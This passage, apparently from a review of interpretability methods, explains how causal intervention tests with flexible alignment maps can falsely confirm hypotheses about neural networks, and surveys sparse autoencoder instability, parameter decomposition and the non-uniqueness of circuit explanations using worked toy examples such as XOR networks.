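None of these conditions concerns how the network reaches its answer. A task with two input bits, a and b, shows why these conditions are enough. The output is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network's hidden layer has two units. The first, h₁, already holds the answer, and the second, h₂, holds a copy of a that no later part of the network uses. The network outputs 1 if h₁ is above 0.5.

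Now take a false hypothesis: this layer stores a, and the network compares it with b only afterwards. To make the hypothesis pass, number the four inputs and let φ write each input's number twice, once in a coordinate u reserved for a and once in a spare coordinate w:

| Input (a, b) | Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | New coordinates (u, w) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | 1 |
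| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (0, 1) | (4, 4) | 0 |

After a swap, u identifies the source and w identifies the base. With (1, 0) as the source and (0, 1) as the base, the new coordinates are (3, 2). The hypothesised algorithm would take a = 1 from the source and b = 1 from the base, and output 0. No input produces (3, 2), so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused point where h₁ is below 0.5, such as (0, 5). The network then outputs 0, as predicted.

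In four of the 16 combinations of source and base, the two inputs are the same and the swap changes nothing. The map can give each of the other 12 its own point on the required side of 0.5, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. The map compares a and b when it picks the point, and the network only reads h₁. The same method would confirm that the layer stores b, or that it stores whether both bits are 1. The general proof extends this idea to infinitely many inputs and several layers.

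A linear map could not have done this. If φ is linear, a swap moves the base's hidden state by an amount that depends only on the difference between source and base, and reversing the difference reverses the movement. Under the hypothesis, putting (1, 1) into (0, 0) should raise h₁ from 0 to 1, and so should putting (0, 0) into (1, 1). These movements are opposites, so at most one can raise h₁. In this example, allowing only linear maps gives the correct result.

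### Random networks that pass

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity, first on small networks for the four-object task. Each network had three layers of 16 units, and each object was a list of four numbers. Linear maps scored much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the results of its checks. But when the maps were reversible neural networks, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

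One algorithm stores a copy of the first object and does all the comparing later. It failed with every kind of map, and its accuracy stayed around 50%. A map trained on only 1,000 pairs reached 99% on those pairs. With 1.28 million pairs, accuracy never got above 55%, even on the training pairs, so a flexible map is less permissive in practice than in theory.

The language-model experiments used a task called *indirect object identification*. Each prompt names two people and then has one give something to the other. For example, the model should continue "Anna and Tom found a coin. Tom gave it to" with "Anna". The hypothesised algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested this hypothesis on four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights by swapping half of the coordinates in a middle layer. Only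 the two larger models learn the task in training, but with non-linear maps, all four scored 100% on the causal test when their weights were still random.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it does not cover these cases. But the score counts only runs with a swap, and in every swap the map can move the activations to values that produce the right name.

The training and test prompts in this experiment were different sentences that used the same names. When the researchers tested the maps on new names, the maps failed on the random 410-million-weight model but still scored 100% on the trained one. The maps for the random model had apparently learned something about the particular names used in training. Testing on new content, not just new combinations of old content, exposes this kind of false success.

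The map needed for a perfect score also became simpler as the 410-million-weight model learned. A map with eight layers scored close to 100% throughout training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. The linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy, which began to rise after about 3,000 training steps.

An explanation therefore seems more trustworthy if a simple map is enough, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have done part of the task. Allowing complex maps makes the test uninformative, but forbidding them could hide mechanisms that store information in a complex form, and researchers have not agreed on how complex a map can be. They had the same argument about probes and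 never settled it.

The best evidence for linear maps comes from networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to decide whether the middle pair matches (x₃ = x₄) and at least one outer pair does too (x₁ = x₂ or x₅ = x₆). One algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does, then requires both. Another checks whether the middle and first pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then accepts either result. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to store the first algorithm's variables in their second layer, and others to store the second algorithm's. When they tested that layer with linear maps, the right algorithm scored perfectly and the wrong one scored about 65% or 75%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms had nearly perfect scores.

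### Dormant pathways

Linear maps can also produce false successes. The simplest linear swap uses a single direction v of length one. If p is how far an input's activations lie along v, the swap changes the base's activations to

h_base + (p_source − p_base) · v.

The direction v determines both what the swap reads from the two inputs and where it writes the difference. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a single direction can combine two unrelated ones, so that the swap reads from the first and writes to the second.

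Their example is a network that outputs its input. It maps x to three hidden units with values (x, 0, x) and computes the output as 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is *disconnected*, so nothing later depends on it. The second is *dormant*, which means it could change the output but is always 0. Swapping the value of either of these two units alone has no effect on the output.

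Swapping along the direction halfway between them, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), with 3 as the base and 7 as the source, changes the hidden units from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3). The output is then 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The swap appears to have replaced the stored input, but the unit that carries it still holds 3. The output changed because the swap used the difference in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

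Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in this example are arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the false and true directions. They argue that the labels are not arbitrary in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

For a real case, Makelov and colleagues studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes almost nothing. The researchers searched for a direction carrying the position signal, once in that block and once in the residual stream. They then swapped the activations along that direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, which should make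 the model choose the wrong name.

They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100% the preference is gone on average, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name:

| What the swap replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
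| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing one direction in the block had a large effect, while replacing the whole block had none. A dormant pathway should produce this pattern, because replacing the whole block gives the dormant direction its ordinary value. The block has 3,072 units but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on what it writes. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, so it is a much better candidate for the signal that the model uses.

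Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using disconnected directions does not make an intervention wrong. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument as saying that the direction in which one part of a network writes a quantity can differ from the direction in which a later part reads it. Suppose an early layer stores a quantity q as (q, q) and a later layer reads only the second number. The first number is disconnected, but swapping along (1, 1) still replaces the quantity the network uses.

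The reply is right that a disconnected part proves nothing by itself. In this example, removing the disconnected part leaves the swap's effect intact, because the second number varies with q in ordinary runs. But in GPT-2's MLP block, the same removal cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, so most of the effect there came from a link that the swap created.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* shows that the problem can arise even without disconnected or dormant directions. A network may have one direction that separates its inputs by some property, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, and another that steers its output, such as the choice between "is" and "are". It may use both for separate purposes and never connect them. A *parasite feature* is a false variable that an alignment map creates by joining two such directions.

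General linear maps do this more easily than rotations, because they can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ · w,

where the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum that measures a difference along r. With a rotation, r and w have to be the same.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a general linear map can join the two directions if the inputs are separated clearly enough. Suppose the two groups of inputs are at least D apart along the reading direction and differ by at most s within each group. Let c be how far a swap moves the activations along the steering direction for each unit of difference it reads. The output changes when the activations pass a threshold at distance t from the centre. A swap between groups has to carry them past it even from the furthest starting point, at distance m on the other side, so cD must exceed m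 + t. A swap within a group should not cross a threshold, so cs must be smaller than g, the shortest distance from any starting point to one. A suitable c exists whenever

(m + t)/D < g/s.

If D = 10, s = 1, m = 2, t = 4 and g = 2, any c between 0.6 and 2 works. The condition does not require the network to link the two directions. A similar theorem covers rotations, but a rotation cannot amplify a difference, so D/2 must be greater than m + t. The values above do not meet that requirement, since D/2 is 5 and m + t is 6.

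The first experiment tested a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The researchers used both rotations and extended maps, which apply a rotation and then a linear transformation to just two of the resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1B, the extended maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number strongly, and more consistently than rotations did. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, they shifted the odds towards the intended verb about 17-fold, compared with 8-fold for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, both methods shifted the odds about 12-fold. The usual restriction to rotations may therefore not prevent false successes, although the researchers did not establish what the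 rotations had found in GPT-2 Medium.

The gender rule's success does little harm because nobody would seriously propose that rule. The second experiment tested whether Llama-3.1-8B carries a 1 when it adds two-digit numbers, as a published benchmark for interpretability methods suggests. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model uses this algorithm, moving the absence of a carry from the second sum to the first should turn 91 into 81.

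Rotations had failed to find such a variable. The extended maps found one that gave the predicted answers with high accuracy, and the researchers examined it in layer 20, where it worked best. To check whether the model used the two coordinates involved, they deleted them. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of coordinates left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than expected by chance, but far too small for a variable that addition is supposed to depend on. The researchers note that other components might have compensated.

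A second check avoids that difficulty. The researchers trained new maps on the same carry signal, but to change the answer by a number n from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time for every n. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when the last digits add up to ten or more. Since the test confirms such a method as readily as it confirms carrying, success with 10 is not evidence that the network carries.

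The geometry supports the same conclusion. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activations to many points on the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. For the carry and the gender rule, activations from ordinary inputs separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. In a genuine case, where a singular or plural subject determines the verb form, activations from ordinary inputs already lay in the regions that produce the matching form.

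Testing on new content exposed the maps for random networks, but it does not expose parasites, because a parasite can follow a simple rule that carries over to new words. In a third experiment, the researchers gave Llama descriptions such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to make the subject's topic control the answer, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training, swaps between topics still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The effect was not clean, since swaps between two subjects with the same topic also shifted the answer.

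### How far linear maps can be trusted

Restricting maps to linear functions is still a useful precaution. It rules out the false hypothesis in the two-bit example, and it identified the right algorithm in the networks built to run a known one. The usual objection is that networks do not always store information linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues list several examples, including the circle of weekdays and the helix of numbers in language models. These two are weak counterexamples, because a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can swap the whole plane. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a better one in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Some of these networks store sequences in a form that is not linear even in this broader sense. A linear search could miss such a mechanism, so the failure of rotations to find a carry in Llama does not prove that there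 is none.

If a linear map scores high on new inputs, the layer's activations distinguish inputs by the hypothesised variable, and a simple change to those activations can make the rest of the network give the answers the algorithm predicts. Showing that the network uses this variable to produce its answers without intervention requires other evidence.

Feucht and colleagues had such evidence for their claim that Llama-3.1-8B counts months by ordinary addition. Their swaps also worked between months and plain sums, although they had not trained their maps on such swaps. Deleting the 28 units they had identified also made the model much worse at adding. The carry hypothesis, which concerns the same model, scored at least as well on swaps, but deleting its two coordinates lowered the model's performance by 0.3 percentage points.

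## Whether a network has one correct set of parts

The 28 units that add in Llama-3.1-8B and the two coordinates that seemed to hold a carry are different kinds of part. The network's design defines the units, whereas a training procedure chose the coordinates. Researchers could also have used the features of a sparse autoencoder, or pieces of the weights. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the choice of part is a hypothesis, which researchers should test like any other.

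### Rotating a layer

Suppose a network adds two numbers, a and b, with a hidden layer of two units and no nonlinear function. The units hold a and b, and the output weights are (1, 1). Now give the units these values instead:

h₁ = 0.6a + 0.8b

h₂ = −0.8a + 0.6b

This rotates the plane of activations by about 53°. The output weights (1.4, −0.2) undo the rotation, because 1.4h₁ − 0.2h₂ = a + b for every a and b. When a = 5 and b = 10, the first network's units hold 5 and 10, the second network's units hold 11 and 2, and both networks output 15.

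Someone who studied single units would find a separate unit for each number in the first network and only mixtures in the second. Someone who considered any direction could find a in the second network too, as 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂. They could equally say that both networks store a + b and a − b and that the output uses only a + b. Both descriptions fit the function equally well. The same construction works in any number of dimensions, and with any reversible linear change instead of the rotation.

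A ReLU breaks this symmetry. Suppose each hidden unit has a ReLU, and let a = 10 and b = 5. The first network still outputs 15. In the second, the units start at 10 and −5, the ReLU turns −5 into 0, and the output is 14. Two kinds of change still leave the output of every ReLU network the same. One can reorder the units, or multiply a unit's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out the second kind in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

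The units of an MLP block are therefore a natural choice for describing its nonlinear steps. But no ReLU acts on the residual stream itself, so apart from some rescaling, the weights that read from it and write to it can absorb any rotation of the stream.

Sparsity can identify directions that the function does not determine. If a and b are rarely nonzero together, most activations lie along two lines. The input (5, 0) uses only one unit in the first network, but in the second it becomes (3, −4), which uses both. An investigator who looks for coordinates that are usually zero will recover a and b from either network.

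Training can favour particular coordinates too. Adam, a common training procedure, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so a rotated layer trains differently from the original. Ordinary weight decay doesn't favour any coordinates, because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which rotation doesn't change. For example, the sum is 2 for both (1, 1) and (1.4, −0.2).

### Dictionaries that disagree

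Sparse autoencoders use sparsity to choose directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the resulting list of directions, or *dictionary*, is *canonical*, meaning unique, complete, and made of features that cannot be broken down further. They studied eight autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

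One test of whether an autoencoder is complete is to add latents to it from a larger one. A latent that duplicates existing information should make the reconstruction worse, because that information is then counted twice, while a latent with new information should improve it. Many of the added latents improved the reconstruction. For GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger autoencoder had no close counterpart in the 768-latent autoencoder, including one for the phrase "make sure".

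The latents in the larger dictionaries could also be divided into smaller parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. It divided a latent for Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

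However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so they leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. The second autoencoder's size was also a choice, and there is no special reason to treat its latents as the basic ones.

Leask and colleagues use colours and shapes to explain why a larger dictionary might combine features. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape, but two must be active at once. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. Feature absorption has a similar cause.

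The latents an autoencoder learns depend on its starting weights as well as its size. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the *random seed*, which sets those weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one and measured each pair's *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two autoencoders with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

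Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of the latents in one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear labels, such as abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, so a single training run can miss features that people would find meaningful.

The amount of disagreement depends on the type of autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared several types on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%:

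| How the autoencoder limits active latents | Average number active | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Keeps only the 64 strongest | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Removing the unstable latents did less harm than removing the stable ones. It had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for their being active less often. They also found that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same subspace, although the individual directions differ. That subspace has an effective size of about 60% of the activation space, far too large to represent one concept.

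Stability reflects something GPT-2 learned, because few latents were stable when the researchers repeated the test on a copy with random weights. Automatic labels could still score well on that copy. But all the runs use the same training objective. If that objective rewards a "blue square" latent, every run may learn one, so a feature's reappearance across seeds doesn't prove that the network uses it as a separate part.

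### Splitting the weights

*Parameter decomposition* divides up the weights, which carry out the computation, instead of the activations they produce. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures the input along one direction, v, and adds that amount of another direction, u, to the output. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any one input.

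To learn which pieces matter, the method trains small networks to predict an importance g from 0 to 1 for each piece on each input, then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. If g is 0, the network's output should hardly change whether the piece stays, shrinks or disappears. A penalty keeps the importances low. The random scaling makes it harder to invent specialised pieces like the "blue square" latent, because they would interfere with the output whenever they were partly switched on for other inputs.

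Bushnaq and colleagues first tried the method on toy networks. One of these compresses five inputs into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. The method found the five expected pieces, one for each input, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000. It did equally well with 40 inputs and ten hidden units.

The researchers met the rotation problem again when they added a layer that passes two activations on unchanged. The method used two pieces for this layer, but any two perpendicular unit vectors u and v would work equally well, since uuᵀ + vvᵀ leaves every point in the plane unchanged. Because almost every input needs both pieces, the researchers treat them as one two-dimensional part, so the choice of directions inside it no longer matters.

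In another toy network, an earlier version of parameter decomposition divided the output weights into 100 pieces, roughly one for each input. The new method found 50 pieces that always worked together as a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier answer was wrong because the limit on how many parts could be active was poorly chosen. They had not known which answer to expect, so even a toy network can have no agreed solution to check a method's results against.

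In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Their version shrinks supposedly unimportant pieces at random and also searches for the combinations that do the most damage when shrunk. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text.

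Two of these pieces, one for queries and one for keys, make the model attend to recent tokens. Both are spread across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only fragments of the mechanism. Deleting the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting other query pieces had little effect.

The number of pieces in use also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available eightfold. *Transcoders*, which are related to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate MLP blocks, used more latents when their dictionaries were larger.

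However, different runs don't find the same pieces. The closest pieces from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. This measure is strict because it multiplies the similarity of two pieces' reading directions by the similarity of their writing directions. Those similarities averaged 0.52 and 0.48, still well below the 0.81 that one common kind of transcoder achieved. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be a range of equally good decompositions.

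The pieces also describe the model imperfectly. When the researchers kept only those marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. Deleting supposedly unimportant pieces could also severely damage the output. When the researchers searched for harmful combinations of deletions, a measure of how far the predictions moved rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. Some sensitivity is expected because many tiny effects can add up, but the researchers think a better decomposition should be more robust.

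### Two networks that draw the same skull

The disagreements so far concern how to divide one network, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that compute the same function with very different internal organisation. Each network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running either network on every point produces an image of a skull. Each unit's activations can also be drawn as an image, which makes it easy to see how the network builds the skull.

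The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. An evolutionary algorithm changed the networks' weights and gradually added units. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layers and activation functions, but random initial weights, and trained it by gradient descent to copy the first network's image of a skull. The two images look identical.

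In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, the two halves match only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the whole image. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation* because the network computes one regularity in several separate places (fractured) and features that should be independent affect each other (entangled).

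The difference doesn't seem to come from a rotation, which can make individual units look untidy even when a network has tidy parts. The researchers also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on treating each weight separately, and the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways while the trained one did not. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this more generally: representations that produce the same outputs can still respond differently to interventions.

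Large models may not be organised like the second skull. The study analyses only three Picbreeder images in depth, and each trained network learned a single image. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might learn symmetry once and reuse it. The second skull's organisation may also not be due to gradient descent. In 2011, Woolley worked with Stanley, who also co-wrote the skull study, to copy Picbreeder images directly using the site's evolutionary algorithm. The resulting networks were larger than the originals, so aiming straight for a fixed target may matter more than using gradient descent.

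People also chose the Picbreeder images at every step, so they may have favoured networks whose parts vary in ways people recognise. A part that looks meaningless to people could still be useful to a network.

Kumar and colleagues cite the bag of heuristics in arithmetic as evidence that language models have the same problem. They also report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right. These answers are weak evidence about how the models add, because a model with one adding mechanism could fail by misreading a list, and a model with several could get every list right. The 28 units that Llama-3.1-8B shares between sums, months, weekdays and hours are evidence against widespread fracture, at least for addition. The small modular-addition networks are another counterexample, since they learned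 a compact set of waves through gradient descent.

### When the parts can be recovered

Under some conditions, data do determine their hidden parts. *Independent component analysis* applies when an unknown linear map has mixed several quantities into at least as many measurements. If the quantities are statistically independent and at most one has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the measurements determine them all up to order and scale.

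The second condition matters because two independent normal quantities with the same spread form a round cloud when plotted against each other. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so the right axes can't be identified from the data. Two independent quantities spread evenly over the same interval fill a square instead, and the right axes are parallel to its sides.

Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. *Sparse coding* tries to recover these features by assuming that each activation vector is a weighted sum of at most k feature directions. If two different combinations gave the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, so one of those directions would be a weighted sum of the others. If no set of 2k directions allows this, each vector comes from only one combination of features. Given enough examples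 covering enough combinations, the directions themselves are then also determined, except for their order and scale.

An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues illustrates this condition. It used artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, eight of them active at a time. Eighty features pointed in general directions, so any 16 of them were independent. The other 20 lay in one plane, where any direction is a weighted sum of two others. Autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The runs agreed much better on the plane than on directions within it. The researchers do not claim this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

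When single directions are ambiguous, an investigator may still be able to recover a whole block of coordinates. Independent subspace analysis does this for groups of quantities that depend on each other but not on quantities in other groups. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider explanations that assign each concept to one such block and intervene only on whole blocks. They prove that a reversible change of coordinates preserves all such explanations if and only if it transforms each block within itself and then at most moves coordinates to new positions. The investigator must also keep track of where each block went.

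The counterexample has two bits, x₁ and x₂, each standing for its own concept. The new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, and y₂ = x₂. No information is lost, but reading x₁ now requires both coordinates. Setting x₁ to 0 while leaving x₂ unchanged requires copying y₂ into y₁, because no fixed value of y₁ works for both values of y₂.

When a network stores the last digit of a number on a circle, the theorem supports treating the circle's plane as the part, rather than either of the plane's axes. The axes might differ between two training runs, but replacing the whole plane has the same effect in both. The theorem assumes the blocks are given, so it doesn't help find them. In a small experiment on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between separately trained autoencoders and found that the interventions had approximately the same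 effects.

Sparsity plausibly holds for much of what a language model represents, since most topics are absent from most texts. But it doesn't hold for the two pieces that direct attention to recent tokens, which mattered at 97% and almost 100% of positions.

Independence is much less plausible. Related topics tend to occur together, and the word "short" always starts with S, a dependence of the kind that leads to feature absorption. The condition on directions also fails for families such as the months, because twelve directions in one plane cannot be linearly independent.

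Even when there is only one right answer, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to *local optima*, solutions that no small change can improve even if better ones exist. Features that are common, vary independently and have their own directions are the best candidates to recover individually. For related values, such as months or digits, it is more realistic to look for a plane or larger block.

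## How many circuits explain one behaviour

Even when researchers agree on what a network's parts are, more than one set of those parts may reproduce the same behaviour. Statisticians face a similar problem when they infer hidden quantities from data. They call a model *identifiable* if different values of its hidden quantities always produce different patterns of data, so that unlimited data would determine the values.

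Suppose someone weighs a cat in a basket many times and gets an average of 5 kg. The cat could weigh 4 kg and the basket 1 kg, or the cat 3 kg and the basket 2 kg. Weighing them together again would make the total more precise but would not show how to divide it. The total is identifiable, but the separate weights are not unless the person also weighs the basket alone.

Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to explanations of networks. A behaviour's explanation is identifiable if exactly one explanation meets a fixed standard of validity. The standard might require a circuit to give the same answers as the full network, or an algorithm to have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Two explanations are *incompatible* if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

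Researchers who study a network have an advantage over statisticians because they can read every weight and test any input. If several explanations still qualify, either the standard for an explanation is too weak or the network produces the behaviour in more than one way.

### Two circuits in one small network

The function *XOR*, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. A network can compute it with four hidden units:

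h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(a − b)

h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

It answers 1 if ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄) is greater than ¼, and 0 otherwise.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | First half: ½(h₁ − 2h₂) | Second half: ½(h₃ + h₄) | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
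| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either half alone gives the right answers, because ½ is still above the threshold. But the halves use different *logic gates* (steps that compute one bit from others). In the first half, h₁ is active if at least one bit is 1 (an OR gate) and h₂ is active if both are (an AND gate), so this half computes "at least one but not both". In the second half, h₃ detects "a but not b" and h₄ detects "b but not a", and the half outputs 1 if either is active.

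This is *redundancy*. Both circuits run on every input, so a full account of the network has to include both. Deleting units one at a time would wrongly suggest that h₂ is essential. The network still works if only h₁, h₃ or h₄ is deleted, but if only h₂ is deleted, it answers 1 when both bits are 1. Deleting h₁ as well makes the network work again.

One circuit can also fit several descriptions (*ambiguity of reading*). The unit h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and could stand for the number of ones in the input or only for whether there is at least one. If the first half runs alone, both descriptions predict the right answer after every swap of h₁ or h₂ between inputs.

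Sometimes more than one explanation fits only because evidence is missing. The last step of the first half could be "h₁ is active and h₂ is not" or "exactly one of them is active". The two rules agree on all four inputs because h₂ is never active without h₁. Taking h₁ from the input (0, 0) and h₂ from (1, 1) makes h₂ active without h₁. The half then comes to −1 and the answer is 0, as the first rule predicts, rather than the 1 predicted by the second.

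The example also shows why the number of circuits can be a poor measure of how many mechanisms a network has. Of the 16 selections of hidden units, six answer every input correctly. Two of these are the halves, and the other four add spare units to one half. If the network had a fifth hidden unit with no effect on the output, each of the six selections could include it or leave it out, and the count would double to 12.

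### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to label the units in each circuit as logic gates so that each unit's label followed from the labels of the units feeding it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

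They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR. They searched for groups of units that could correspond to each algorithm's gates and tested the matches with interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. More than one algorithm can therefore fit even without the unrestricted alignment maps that can make any algorithm fit.

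These totals overstate how many different ideas fit the network. Some of the circuits add spare parts to others, as in the example above. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. The first two match on every hidden unit's label and differ only in what the output gate does with a combination of values that no input produces.

They also tried 56 logical formulas for XOR on that network, and four fitted. One amounts to "at least one, and not both". The second amounts to "not (both or neither)", which uses the same units with 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two repeat a step of the second. All four therefore rely on the same two facts about the input, although either of two units could stand for "at least one".

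The networks rarely had only one explanation, which matters more than the totals. Méloux and colleagues trained many networks with hidden layers two to five units wide to compute various logic gates. Fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. From the narrowest networks to the widest, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. The number of readings is a lower bound because the researchers checked only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

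Training to a lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms but did not remove the problem. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

Training on more tasks had a clearer effect. In networks of a fixed width, the number of explanations per network fell as the number of gates computed at once rose from one to four, then showed no clear change. This is probably because networks that compute more gates have fewer spare units. The same effect could reduce the number of explanations in language models, which do many things with the same weights, but those models are also far wider.

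In a larger test, the team trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could list circuits only in its last layers, which contain ten units, and found 3,209 that worked. Each one, joined to the intact earlier layers, is a working circuit for the whole network. This shows that networks trained on tasks other than logic gates can also have many working circuits. But all these circuits could share the same earlier layers, so the result does not show that the network recognises digits in thousands of ways.

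### Disjoint circuits in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, since even GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections through which one component can receive another's output. Researchers use automatic search procedures instead.

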